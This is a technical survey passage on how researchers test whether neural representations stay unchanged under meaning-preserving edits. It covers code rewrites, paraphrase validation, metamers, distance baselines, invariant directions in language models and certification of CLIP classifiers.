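No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. For any program P, let Q be a program that receives a number n, runs P for n steps, and outputs 1 if P has finished by then and 0 otherwise. Let Z be a program that always outputs 0. If P never finishes, Q always outputs 0 and is equivalent to Z. If P does finish, Q outputs 1 for every large enough n and is not equivalent to Z. A procedure that decided equivalence would therefore also decide whether P finishes, and no procedure can do that for every P.

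This rules out a universal checker for arbitrary pairs of programs, but researchers can still create pairs with a rewrite that they have proved safe in advance. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, use six such rewrites to train code models, and give a correctness argument for each. One of them turns

while (p) {B} into for (; p; ) {B}.

Both loops test the condition p, run the block B if p is true, and test p again. The empty slots in the second loop do nothing. The argument holds for every p and B, so nobody has to examine the particular program.

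The opposite rewrite, from a for-loop to a while-loop, can change what the program does if the loop contains the command "continue". A for-loop that counts from 0 to 9 has its counting step in the header, and the rewrite moves that step to the end of the block. If the block runs "continue" when the counter is 3, the original loop skips the rest of the block, adds one and goes on to 4. The rewritten loop skips the counting step as well, so it stays at 3 and runs forever. He and colleagues therefore apply the rewrite only to loops without "continue".

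Another rewrite by He and colleagues replaces x += 1 with x = x + 1. The two are equivalent for plain numbers, but not for Python lists. If a and b are two names for the same list, a += [2] changes the list under both names, whereas a = a + [2] creates a new list for a and leaves b unchanged. Python source code does not declare whether a variable holds a number or a list, so they apply the rewrite everywhere and call it a heuristic. They argue that this is acceptable because their data consist mainly of competition programs, which mostly do arithmetic on plain numbers.

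Dead code is code that never runs or whose result the program never uses. Finding all the dead code in an existing program is undecidable too, but adding some is easy. A block under the condition "if false" cannot run, and a calculation stored under a new name that nothing reads cannot change the output. Such a calculation can still change the running time, which equivalence of outputs ignores. This matters in a password checker whose timing might reveal part of the password.

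Formal equivalence also does not account for what programmers write for one another. Renaming price_with_tax to x7 throughout a program does not change what the program computes, but it removes a useful description. An encoder for finding duplicate programs should probably ignore this change, but an encoder for a tool that explains code to beginners should not.

### Linguistic rules in place of small distances

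Researchers who wanted a formal standard for language first borrowed one from image recognition, which requires a model to give the same answer for every input within a small distance ε of the original. For text, this is the distance between word vectors. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that this standard does not suit language. Almost every point near the vector for "movie" corresponds to no word, so a model can fail the test on an input that no text could produce. Restricting the test to real words solves that problem but still allows only word-for-word replacement, which cannot turn "the movie was good" into "an enjoyable thriller". Closeness is also a poor guide to meaning, because word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are often close together.

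Their alternative, semantic robustness, replaces distance with linguistic rules. It relies on an oracle, an idealised judge that always solves the task correctly and rejects any text to which the task does not apply. In a task about film reviews, the oracle would reject a recipe for mushroom risotto. A rule R takes a text s and produces a set of new texts, S′, all of which the oracle accepts. If the model's performance is p on the original and p′ on a new text, the model is semantically robust to R, within a tolerance τ, when

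average of p′ over S′ ≥ p − τ.

If the model's performance p is 90% and the tolerance τ is five percentage points, its average performance on the rewritten texts must be at least 85%. In a stricter, two-sided version, which La Malfa and Kwiatkowska call bounded invariance, the average must also be no higher than p + τ, which is 95% here.

Both versions concern performance, and neither requires the model to keep its answer, let alone its representation. One of the rules, "shallow negation", turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", and a model is robust to it only if its answer changes. A rule can serve as T only if it also preserves meaning, which the definition does not require. In practice, somebody also has to write the rules and stand in for the oracle. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska generated their test sentences from templates, which controls the meaning but limits the variety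 of the language.

### Another network as the standard

Nanda and colleagues observed that most research on robustness implicitly takes a person as the reference, since a change is "irrelevant" if people don't notice it or don't care. They proposed replacing the person with a second neural network, whose representations researchers can inspect directly, so that no human has to judge individual pairs.

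Call the reference network m₁ and the network under test m₂. As before, two inputs x and x′ count as "identically represented" by m₁ if their vectors differ by at most a small share δ of the original vector's length. To find such an x′, the researchers start with an image of random pixels and compute the distance between its representation and that of x. They then work out how a slight change to each pixel would affect this distance, and adjust all the pixels a little in the direction that reduces it:

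x′ ← x′ − α∇‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖.

∇ is the list of those effects and α is the step size. This is gradient descent on the pixels, with the weights held fixed. After enough steps, m₁ represents x′ almost exactly as it represents x.

The last step is to show both images to m₂. Repeating the search for a whole set of images X gives a matching set X′, and the measure, Similarity Through Inverted Representations or STIR, is

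STIR(m₂ | m₁, X) = (1/k) Σ S(m₂(X), m₂(X′)),

where the sum runs over k repetitions and S is an index of similarity between two sets of vectors. Nanda and colleagues used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of the two sets and reaches 1 when they match.

They tested pairs of ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Some had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly despite small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. Within each matched pair, the two networks differed only in their random starting weights.

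| Pair of networks | CKA on the original images | STIR, in the two directions | Worst-case STIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 |
| One of each, with the adversarially trained network as reference | 0.536 | 0.509 | 0.070 |
| One of each, with the ordinary network as reference | 0.536 | 0.405 | 0.054 |

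The CKA column compares how two networks represent the same unaltered photographs. By that measure the two ordinary networks are nearly the same, but many changes that one of them ignores affect the other. These two networks gave the reconstructed images the same label only 52% or 35% of the time, depending on which was the reference, against about 90% for the adversarially trained pair. Similar representations of ordinary photographs are therefore weak evidence of shared invariances. Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, found the same disagreement between CKA and STIR when they retrained an image network on a new dataset. Its early layers barely changed according to CKA, but STIR showed that they had lost some invariances and acquired others.

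The worst-case column comes from a different search, which looks for images that m₁ represents identically and m₂ represents as differently as possible. It found such images for every pair, so the score describes only the images a given search finds, not every change that leaves the reference network's representation the same. STIR also shares a limitation with CKA, which does not change when a whole set of vectors is rotated, shifted or uniformly rescaled. If m₂ gave every reconstructed image twice the original's vector, STIR would be 1 even though every representation had changed.

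Inputs that a network represents identically often do not mean the same thing to people or to other networks. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for images that ten image classifiers represented in the same way as an original, and asked people to sort the results into 16 categories. When the search matched the last layers, people did little better than chance and many of the images looked like noise, although the networks still classified them like the originals. Speech-recognition networks produced a similar result with sounds. Whether other networks could recognise an image was a good predictor of whether people could, so each network seems to have some invariances of its own.

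Adversarial training brings the invariances of at least some networks closer to those of human vision. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, showed people a reconstructed image and asked whether it looked more like the original or like the noise from which the reconstruction had started. People chose the original 96% of the time for an adversarially trained ResNet18 and 0.17% of the time for an ordinary one. For VGG16, an older design, adversarial training raised the figure only to 39%. The researchers paid each worker $7.50 to judge 100 images, which becomes expensive across dozens of networks, so they also tried an automatic measure of visual similarity. It ranked the networks much as people did, but its scores were much lower, such as 54% for one ImageNet model that people scored at 99.5%.

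The result also depends on the search. When Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues made the search favour images that looked unlike the original, every network appeared to share almost nothing with human vision. Even ordinary networks did better when the search favoured natural-looking images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches without gradients and finds images that are far from the starting point and vary from run to run.

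A change that many networks are invariant to is more likely to be irrelevant to the task than a change that only one is invariant to, so it helps to use several reference networks. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), the search switches between networks every few steps, and the resulting images can be recognisable to people even when the search matches activations in late layers.

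Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, extended the comparison to 80 image networks in 15 design families. They used each network's features to predict human brain responses, then searched for images that left one family's predictions nearly unchanged. The error was 0.087 within that family but 0.413 in other families, on a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the average squared difference between predictions for two unrelated photographs. These errors measure differences in predicted brain responses, not in the networks' full representations.

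The method does not transfer easily to text, because words, unlike pixels, cannot be adjusted slightly. The choice of δ is also a difficulty. With δ = 0, the result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a standard language model almost surely represents no other text identically to a given prompt. With any larger δ, someone has to choose the value, and which texts count as the same depends on that choice.

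A reference network is useful for checking whether an update has preserved an older model's invariances, but it doesn't reliably show which changes preserve meaning, because it may represent an image of a dog and a patch of noise in the same way.

### Negation, translation and tone

Deleting "not" from a sentence reverses its claim, but measures of word overlap would rate the two versions as close paraphrases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) avoids this problem by instructing the model that writes its paraphrases not to use negations. This is prudent, but it also excludes valid rewrites such as "It is not true that the parcel arrived on time" for "The parcel arrived late". Studies that probe models for truth, by contrast, negate statements to create pairs with opposite truth values.

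Negating a condition in code can preserve the program's meaning. One of the rewrites used by He and colleagues negates the condition of an if-statement and swaps its two branches, so each case still leads to the same block. The equivalent in natural language is to change "Did the parcel arrive?" to "Is it false that the parcel arrived?" and swap yes and no in the answer key. Both versions request the same information, but a test that requires the same word in reply to both will record a correct answer as an error.

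A good translation usually preserves a label such as "complaint", but it can lose finer distinctions such as tense. Wahle points out that Chinese verbs have no tenses, so one form covers "eat", "ate" and "will eat", and readers have to get the time from context or additional words. If the translator leaves those words out, the result is vaguer than the original. An encoder that gave the English and Chinese versions exactly the same vector would have to discard the tense of the English or supply one for the Chinese. For translation, then, it may be more reasonable to require invariance of particular content, such as who did what, than equality of the whole vector.

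Whether tone belongs to the meaning depends on the task. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rewrite factual and mathematical questions in formal, casual, polite, confident and other tones. The answers to these questions do not depend on politeness. In the online shop, however, writing "My parcel is late AGAIN" instead of "My parcel is late" might affect which message a person reads first. The same goes for emphasis. "The courier lost my parcel" and "My parcel was lost" are both complaints, but only the first blames someone.

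### How researchers check the pairs

Most large studies generate paraphrases with a language model and then filter them. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite each question and discarded rewrites that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then used the same model to check whether both versions asked for exactly the same information. Finally, they used a separate model to test whether each version implied the other. Both directions matter because "My chihuahua is sick" implies "My dog is sick", but not the reverse.

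Five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the filter on 98.0% and 96.9% of pairs from two sets of factual questions, 94.6% from a set of competition mathematics problems, and 92.4% from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Word problems are probably harder to paraphrase because every quantity and relation has to stay the same. A simple extra check is to require both versions to contain exactly the same numbers, as *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) does for mathematics questions. This would detect a lost digit, but not a change from "five more than" to "five less than".

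Romanou and colleagues concentrated on the four changes they considered most likely to damage a question: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. A judge model marked only five of 2,400 questions as damaged, or 0.2%. These included cases where the change broke up a phrase such as "greater than" or removed an "of" between two quantities. The true rate may be higher, because the judge and human annotators agreed on 94.0% of the sample that both rated. If the judge also marked almost nothing as damaged in that sample, most of the other 6% must be questions that people marked as damaged and the judge did not. The three annotators agreed with one another on 89.2%, so some of these cases are probably matters of opinion.

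Judge models also have weaknesses. *SPARTA* (2025) found that common definitions of a paraphrase, such as "alternative expressions of the same meaning", were too broad for a model to apply reliably. It therefore added detailed instructions, a five-point scale and ten examples, and accepted only pairs with the top score.

A round-trip check translates a text into another language and back, then compares the result with the original. A match does not prove that the first translation is good. Translating "He kicked the bucket" word for word into German and back can restore the English perfectly, although the German sentence does not mean that he died. The check can also reject a good translation because of a mistake on the way back. A similar check works better for programs. If a compiler turns two programs into identical machine code, they are equivalent, assuming that the compiler is correct.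 Different machine code does not prove that the programs behave differently. Running both on test inputs can reveal a difference but cannot prove that there is none.

### What a few bad pairs do to a score

Suppose a share ε of the pairs in a test do not preserve meaning. The model changes its answer on a fraction r of the valid pairs and a fraction q of the invalid ones. The test then reports

(1 − ε)r + εq.

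Suppose 2% of the pairs are invalid because the change altered the meaning, and the model changes its answer on 80% of those, as it often should. If the model's true rate of inconsistency is 20%, the measured rate will be 21.2%, which is close enough. But if the true rate is 1%, the measured rate will be 2.6%, more than twice the true one. Mistakes in the test therefore account for a larger share of the measured inconsistency when the model is better.

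Faghih and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They repeated the GSM8K experiment with a second judge, GPT-5, and kept only the paraphrases that both judges accepted, which raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7%. They measured how often a model's answer to the original question differed from its most common answer across the paraphrases. With the second judge, this rate fell from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.09% to 1.98% for GPT-4.1. It changed little for weaker models, falling from 13.68% to 13.10% for Llama-3 8B and rising from 17.70% to 18.78% for Qwen-3 0.6B.

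A stricter judge may also discard valid paraphrases that are difficult, so invalid pairs are not the only possible explanation. The number of discarded paraphrases is a poor guide to how many invalid pairs the judge has caught. Using GPT-5 as the second judge reduced the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.4 to 7.3. Using GPT-5.4-mini reduced it to 4.4, yet GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell only to 2.18%.

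Invalid pairs, whose two texts differ in meaning, can even reverse a ranking of encoders by invariance. Suppose that valid paraphrases move encoder A's vectors by 0.10 on average, where 1 is the typical distance between unrelated texts, and move encoder B's by 0.13. A is more invariant. A is also more sensitive to real changes of meaning, so invalid pairs move its vectors by 1.0 and B's by only 0.2. If 5% of the pairs are invalid, the average over all pairs is 0.145 for A and 0.134 for B, and B appears more invariant because it is less sensitive to meaning. The median would be affected much less than the mean, since a few large values barely shift it.

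Filters can introduce the opposite error. Romanou and colleagues used an embedding model, which represents whole texts as vectors, to compare their altered questions with the originals, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.962. They present this as additional support for pairs they had already checked by other means. A study of representation invariance that kept only pairs with high cosine similarity would discard the paraphrases that move the representation most, and would then find that paraphrases hardly move it.

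## Measuring how far a representation moves

Once people or filters have checked that the two inputs in each pair, x and T(x), share a meaning, researchers can measure invariance directly. They choose a layer and a way of turning its output into one vector, encode both inputs, and compute the distance between the vectors. They then divide that distance by the typical distance between unrelated inputs, and report the average and largest results across all pairs.

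In *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) define invariance by the unnormalised distance, ‖h(x) − h(T(x))‖. They propose assessing generalisability separately, by testing the representation on many different tasks.

### Choosing what to compare

A transformer's state at each layer is a table with one row per word piece, which researchers have to turn into a single vector. They usually keep only the last row, average the rows, or join the last few rows end to end (concatenation). Averaging discards much of the information about word order, so a paraphrase that rearranges a sentence tends to move the average less than the other two vectors. Concatenation matches rows by position, so the measured movement can be large just because the paraphrase ends on a different word.

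*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) compared these options on DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, using about 2,000 short English sentences. Averaging gave higher similarity than concatenation for paraphrases, and lower similarity for sentences with the same grammatical pattern but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Using the last row alone gave similar but weaker patterns.

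The scale of the coordinates also matters, because a few coordinates with large values can dominate a distance. Ahtesham and Zhong standardise each coordinate before measuring anything, by subtracting its average over all their texts and dividing by its standard deviation. This solves the rescaling problem from the parcel classifier, because multiplying a coordinate by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten and leaves the standardised values the same.

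Standardising does not undo changes that mix coordinates. The Mahalanobis distance does:

√((u − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − v)),

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the representations. Its value stays the same under any invertible linear change of the vectors. The drawback is that it magnifies directions in which the representations hardly vary, where the movement may be mostly noise.

### Distances and the baseline

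The Euclidean distance between vectors u and v is ‖u − v‖, the straight-line distance between them. The cosine distance is

1 − (u·v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖),

which is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. It ignores length, so an encoder whose vectors doubled in length under T would have a cosine distance of zero without being invariant.

A distance of 0.05 may be large or small, depending on how far apart the encoder places texts that have nothing to do with each other. The average distance between such texts is the baseline distance, and the baseline ratio is

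R = average of d(h(x), h(T(x))) / average of d(h(x), h(x′)),

where d is the chosen distance and x′ is an input unrelated to x. R is 0 for an exactly invariant encoder. It is 1 if rewording a text moves its vector as far as replacing the text with a different one.

Suppose two encoders give these results on the same texts:

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity, paraphrases | 0.95 | 0.85 |
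| Average cosine similarity, unrelated texts | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Average cosine distance, paraphrases | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Baseline distance | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Baseline ratio | 0.71 | 0.19 |

B preserves meaning better than A, even though A gives paraphrases a higher raw similarity. A also gives unrelated texts a similarity of 0.93, so a paraphrase moves A's vector 71% as far as an unrelated text would, compared with 19% for B.

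High similarity between unrelated texts can arise when all of an encoder's vectors share a large common part, as in the earlier example of adding 100 to every entry. If this common part m is much longer than the rest, the cosine distance between u + m and v + m is approximately

‖(u − v)⊥‖² / (2‖m‖²),

where (u − v)⊥ is the part of u − v at right angles to m. Doubling the length of m divides every cosine distance by about four. The factor 2‖m‖² appears in both halves of R and cancels. With Euclidean distance the problem never arises, because subtracting the two vectors removes m.

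Ratios based on different distances are not comparable. For vectors of length 1, ‖u − v‖² equals twice the cosine distance, so Euclidean distance is proportional to the square root of cosine distance. If every pair had the average similarity in the table, the Euclidean ratios would be 0.85 for A and 0.43 for B.

The ratio also depends on where the unrelated texts come from. If all of them are complaints about late parcels, they will be closer together than a mixture of complaints, recipes and football reports. If this halved encoder B's baseline distance to 0.40, its ratio would rise from 0.19 to 0.38 without any change in how it handles paraphrases.

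An average can also hide a few large movements. Encoder B's average of 0.15 could come from twenty paraphrases that each move the vector by 0.15, or from nineteen that move it by 0.10 and one that moves it by 1.10. That last paraphrase would be 1.4 times as far from its original as a typical unrelated text. Reporting the largest movement, or the level that only 5% of pairs exceed, would distinguish the two cases.

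### Matched changes of meaning

An encoder can have a low baseline ratio without tracking meaning, because unrelated texts usually share fewer words than paraphrases do. Suppose an encoder only records which words a message contains, and every message has ten different words. A paraphrase keeps six of them, and an unrelated message shares one by chance. The cosine similarity is the number of shared words divided by ten, so the distances are 0.4 and 0.9 and the ratio is 0.44. Although this ratio suggests partial invariance to rewording, changing "late" to "early" changes the meaning and moves the vector by only 0.1, a quarter as far as the paraphrase, because nine of the ten words stay the same.

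Researchers therefore need to compare meaning-changing edits with paraphrases that keep a similar share of the words. Changing "late" to "overdue" also keeps nine words out of ten. The word-recording encoder's representation moves by 0.1 for both edits, which shows that it reflects changes in wording rather than meaning.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) shows how much this matching matters. It audits software that applies a fixed cut-off to the cosine similarity of two texts to decide whether they still mean the same. Frias measured word overlap as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's collection, the reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and the restatements about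 0.06.

With these unmatched edits, reversals moved the representation less than restatements in 180 of 180 comparisons, covering nine encoder configurations and 20 original texts. The restatements moved it between 2.6 and 10.3 times as far. Frias then used a design that varies meaning and wording separately. The examples here are invented, for the instruction "Leave the parcel with a neighbour":

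| | Most words kept | Few words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | "Leave the package with a neighbour" | "Next door can take my delivery" |
| Opposite instruction | "Never leave the parcel with a neighbour" | "Hand my delivery to nobody but me" |

Comparing within a column holds the wording roughly constant. The reversals moved the representation more than the restatements did in 29 of the 36 within-column comparisons (nine configurations, two tasks and two levels of overlap).

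The choice of test also changes how capable the encoders appear. Frias used the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning gets a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. Guessing gives 0.5. On the unmatched edits the AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 cases, so every reversal had a higher similarity to its original than any restatement did. On the balanced set the same configurations scored between 0.44 and 0.815. The two strongest reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling complete reversals from paraphrases with the same high overlap.

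Unmatched edits still matter in practice because people make them when they write. Frias tested a deployed system whose cut-off was a cosine similarity of 0.60. The system flagged none of 56 edits that changed the meaning, all of which scored at least 0.83. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A stricter cut-off is not a general solution, and a fixed cosine value is a poor definition of invariance, because the best cut-off differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with high overlap and pairs with low overlap.

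The test was small, with ten pairs per task in each cell of the design and one person assigning the labels. Several of the nine configurations were variants of the same model, so the 36 comparisons are not independent. The result of 29 out of 36 suggests that matching removes the reversal effect, but it is weaker as an estimate of how often encoders put meaning first.

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, compare harmless and meaning-changing edits that add the same number of words. They insert a word at a random place in a sentence, either an article such as "the" to keep the meaning or "not" to change it. They then plot how similar each kind of edited sentence is to its original, and measure how much the two curves overlap, from 0 for complete separation to 1 for identical curves. For GroNLP, a Dutch model, the overlap was 0.02 on short descriptions of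 job skills. With FastText, an older method, the sentences with "not" were closer to the originals than those with an extra article.

The overlap score does not show which curve lies closer to the original, so a FastText-like encoder could score well with the curves in reverse order. The score needs to be read together with the plot. Random insertion also produces ungrammatical sentences, and an encoder might react to the bad grammar, so Keuren and colleagues added a check for the English texts using negations that were more grammatical.

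### Directions of wording and directions of meaning

A distance reduces movement in thousands of coordinates to one number. Two studies, including Ahtesham and Zhong's search for invariant directions, instead examine the movement direction by direction.

In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) studied nine language models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, using 1,400 groups of sentences. Each group starts from one sentence, such as "What is the official language of France?", and contains 20 paraphrases of it, ten questions on the same topic ("What is the national currency of France?") and ten on other topics ("What is the longest river in South America?"). They used the last row of the table at each layer as the representation. They used half of each group to find the directions and kept the other half for testing.

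For each edited sentence, let δ be the movement from the original's vector. Multiplying δ by itself as a column and a row gives a table, δδᵀ, and averaging these tables over the paraphrases gives P. The same average over the changes of meaning gives M. For a direction v, written as a vector of length 1, vᵀPv is the average squared movement along v caused by paraphrases, and vᵀMv is the average caused by changes of meaning. The goal is to make the ratio

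λ(v) = vᵀMv / vᵀPv

as large as possible. At a maximum, a small change in v leaves the ratio unchanged. Setting its derivative to zero gives

Mv = λPv,

a generalised eigenvalue problem, for which standard software exists. The solutions with the largest λ are the directions that Dasgupta and colleagues call invariant.

An example with two coordinates shows the reason for using a ratio. Suppose paraphrases cause average squared movements of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, changes of meaning cause 16 and 4, and movements along the two coordinates are uncorrelated. Principal component analysis (PCA) applied to the changes of meaning would select the first coordinate, because they cause the most movement there. The eigenvector step selects the second, because the ratio of squared movement from changes of meaning to squared movement from paraphrases is 4/1 = 4 there, compared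 with 16/9 ≈ 1.8 along the first.

Real representations have thousands of coordinates, and ten paraphrases can move a vector in at most ten independent directions. In all the others, vᵀPv is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Dasgupta and colleagues add a small constant to P's diagonal, which makes the ratio finite. But a direction may still score well only because none of those ten paraphrases moved the vector along it, so the test on held-out sentences is essential.

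For that test, they split each representation into its component along the invariant directions and a remainder, which they call the nuisance component. They replaced the invariant component of the original sentence with that of another sentence, let the model continue from the altered state, and used the KL divergence to measure how much its next-word probabilities changed.

| Source of the new component | Change in next-word probabilities across the nine models |
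|---|---|
| A paraphrase | 0.034–0.052 |
| A changed meaning within the same group | 0.337–0.427 |
| A different group | 0.974–0.986 |

The pattern is consistent with these directions carrying meaning, but the small effect of paraphrases is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method selects directions along which paraphrases hardly move the representation. Swapping in a paraphrase's component therefore changes the state very little, and almost any model would then give similar probabilities. In the model shown, swapping the nuisance component changed the output by similar amounts whether the new component came from a paraphrase or from a sentence with another meaning. If that component held only wording, neither swap should have had much effect on what the model predicts about the content. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the component probably still contains some meaning.

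Their directions are also local, since each group has its own set. Ahtesham and Zhong look for a single set of 256 directions that serves all 1,400 groups, with at most 32 of the directions describing any one change of meaning. To score a set of directions, they divide the squared movement that each change of meaning causes along them by the average squared movement from paraphrases in the same group. They then average these ratios. A score above 1 means that changes of meaning cause more movement than paraphrases do.

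In seven language models, the learned directions scored between 1.05 and 2.05. Random directions, which roughly represent the space as a whole, scored between 0.57 and 0.86. Because these scores are below 1, paraphrases typically moved the untreated representation more than changes of meaning did. This agrees with Frias's result for unmatched edits, as many of the meaning-changing sentences differ from the original in only a word or two. Directions chosen by PCA scored between 0.58 and 0.93, so looking for large movement was not enough to find directions that respond more to changes of meaning than to paraphrases.

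The score varies widely with the kind of change:

| Change of meaning | Llama | Qwen | GLM | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different entity | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Different attribute | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Different relation | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.27 | 0.81 |
| Different quantity | 1.52 | 1.53 | 1.76 | 0.91 |
| Different time | 2.32 | 1.66 | 2.05 | 1.46 |
| Negation | 3.80 | 3.57 | 4.82 | 1.69 |

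Replacing "dolphins" with "whales" moves the representation less along the supposedly invariant directions than a paraphrase does. Ahtesham and Zhong suggest that swapping entities resembles ordinary variation in vocabulary. They found the same weakness in a separate set of 210 pairs, in which the changes of meaning altered only a word or short phrase and the paraphrases were similarly close to the original. In that set, entity swaps scored 0.65 to 1.15, while changes of predicate, such as "hunting" to "sleeping", scored 2.26 to 4.02.

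The researchers left two of eight kinds of paraphrase out of training at a time to test whether the directions depend on the kinds used to find them. When they left out questions and passive sentences, the score was higher on those kinds than on the kinds used in training. When they left out simplified and verbose paraphrases, the score on those kinds fell to between 60% and 69% of the training score, though it stayed above 1 in every model. Changing the model that wrote the paraphrases could have a larger effect. Directions learned from Qwen's paraphrases kept between 31% and 71% of their score on Mistral's, whereas directions learned from Mistral's scored higher on Qwen's. An encoder can therefore look more or less invariant depending on who or what wrote the paraphrases.

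In their intervention test, Ahtesham and Zhong took a sentence whose meaning had been changed and removed from its representation the contribution of the 32 directions that best described the change. This moved the model's next-word probabilities towards those for the original sentence, by a median of 7% to 29% of the KL divergence between them. As a control, which the swap test lacks, they removed an equally long contribution along other learned directions, and this had almost no effect. The 32 directions therefore influence the output, but account for only part of the change.

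Keeping only the learned directions does not generally make paraphrases easier to recognise, either. In another test, Ahtesham and Zhong matched each paraphrase with the nearest of the 1,400 original sentences. With Llama's full vectors, the nearest sentence was the correct one for 42% of paraphrases, compared with 40% with the 256 learned directions. The learned directions did slightly better than the full vectors for Mistral and Qwen, but worse for the other five models. They beat 256 directions chosen by PCA in all seven models, so they are still an efficient summary of the full vectors.

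### From layer to layer

The choice of layer can change the result as much as the choice of model. Acevedo and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-V3 the similarity between paraphrases is low in the early layers, high in the central ones and lower again at the last. The early layers receive different words in a different order. A plausible explanation is that later layers combine those words into a shared meaning, which raises the similarity, and that the last layer prepares the next word of output, which lowers it.

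Their similarity score does not use the distance between a sentence and its paraphrase. For each sentence they find the nearest other sentence, then check how near the paraphrases of those two sentences are to each other, as a rank among all the paraphrases. They repeat this starting from the paraphrases. With N sentences, the score is

1 − (sum of all the ranks) / N².

If the two arrangements are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 each way, so the ranks add up to about N² and the score is near 0. Random pairs of sentences scored 0 at every layer. If every nearest neighbour matches, all the ranks are 1 and the score is close to 1. But the score would also be close to 1 if rewording shifted every vector by the same large amount in the same direction. A high score therefore means that paraphrases keep the relations between sentences, which is a weaker property than representation invariance.

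In a second test, Acevedo and colleagues used cosine similarity directly to compare each sentence with all the paraphrases. At the best layer, the correct paraphrase was among the three most similar for 85% of sentences. They then estimated the part of each representation that carries meaning by averaging the vectors of the sentence's translations into six languages. Removing the component along that average lowered the success rate to 66%. Removing a similar component for grammar, found by averaging the vectors of sentences with the same grammatical pattern, raised it to 90%. On the neighbour-based score, however, removing grammar made paraphrases less similar, so whether the grammatical component hides the shared meaning or helps to express it depends on the measure.

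The two studies of invariant directions also find them in the middle of the network, though less exclusively. Dasgupta and colleagues report the clearest separation in middle to late layers. Ahtesham and Zhong's score for Falcon rises from 1.31 at layer 4 to 1.91 at layer 12, then falls to 1.05 at layer 28. At layer 4, the score is already 1.83 for Llama and 14.03 for Gemma. Gemma's score is that high only because paraphrases cause almost no movement along the learned directions at that layer, so the ratio's denominator is close to zero. Ahtesham and Zhong choose layers by several measures together and do not treat the high score as a better result. The baseline ratio has a similar weakness in any layer where even unrelated texts have nearly the same vector.

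### The worst case

All the results so far come from samples of edits, so the largest movement measured is only a lower bound on the largest possible movement. If 1% of valid paraphrases move a representation a long way, a random sample of 100 paraphrases has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. With a sample of 300, the chance falls to 5%.

A deliberate search can find rare cases more quickly, as the worst-case version of STIR did for pairs of image networks. However, a search that finds no large movement does not prove that there is none. Proof is possible when the set of edits is small enough to check in full. If a message has six words with four safe synonyms each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 versions, including the original, and a computer can encode them all. The result holds only for that list of synonyms, and open-ended paraphrasing has no such list.

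The aim of certification is to prove a result for a continuous range of changes. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP, a family of models that encode images and captions as vectors of length 1 in the same space. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of a samosa", and chooses the caption whose vector is closest.

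Suppose the question is whether the answer stays the same as a gyoza becomes more triangular. Yang and colleagues encode one caption for an ordinary gyoza and another for a triangular one. These two caption vectors define a plane. They split the image's vector into a part in the plane, of length r, and a remainder z⊥ at right angles to it. They then rotate only the part in the plane:

γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥.

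Here e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the plane, and the angle φ represents how triangular the gyoza is. Along this path, the lead of one class over another has the form

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C come from the caption vectors and the image. The answer can change only where a lead reaches zero, and a short calculation finds every such angle. Between those angles the answer is certain to stay the same. In their example it remains "gyoza" for 77% of the way to the triangular caption and then changes to "samosa".

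As an invented example, let A = 0.3, B = −0.4 and C = 0.1. The lead is 0.4 at φ = 0 and falls to zero at φ = 48.4 degrees. With only two classes, the answer is guaranteed not to change at any angle from 0 up to that point, including untested ones.

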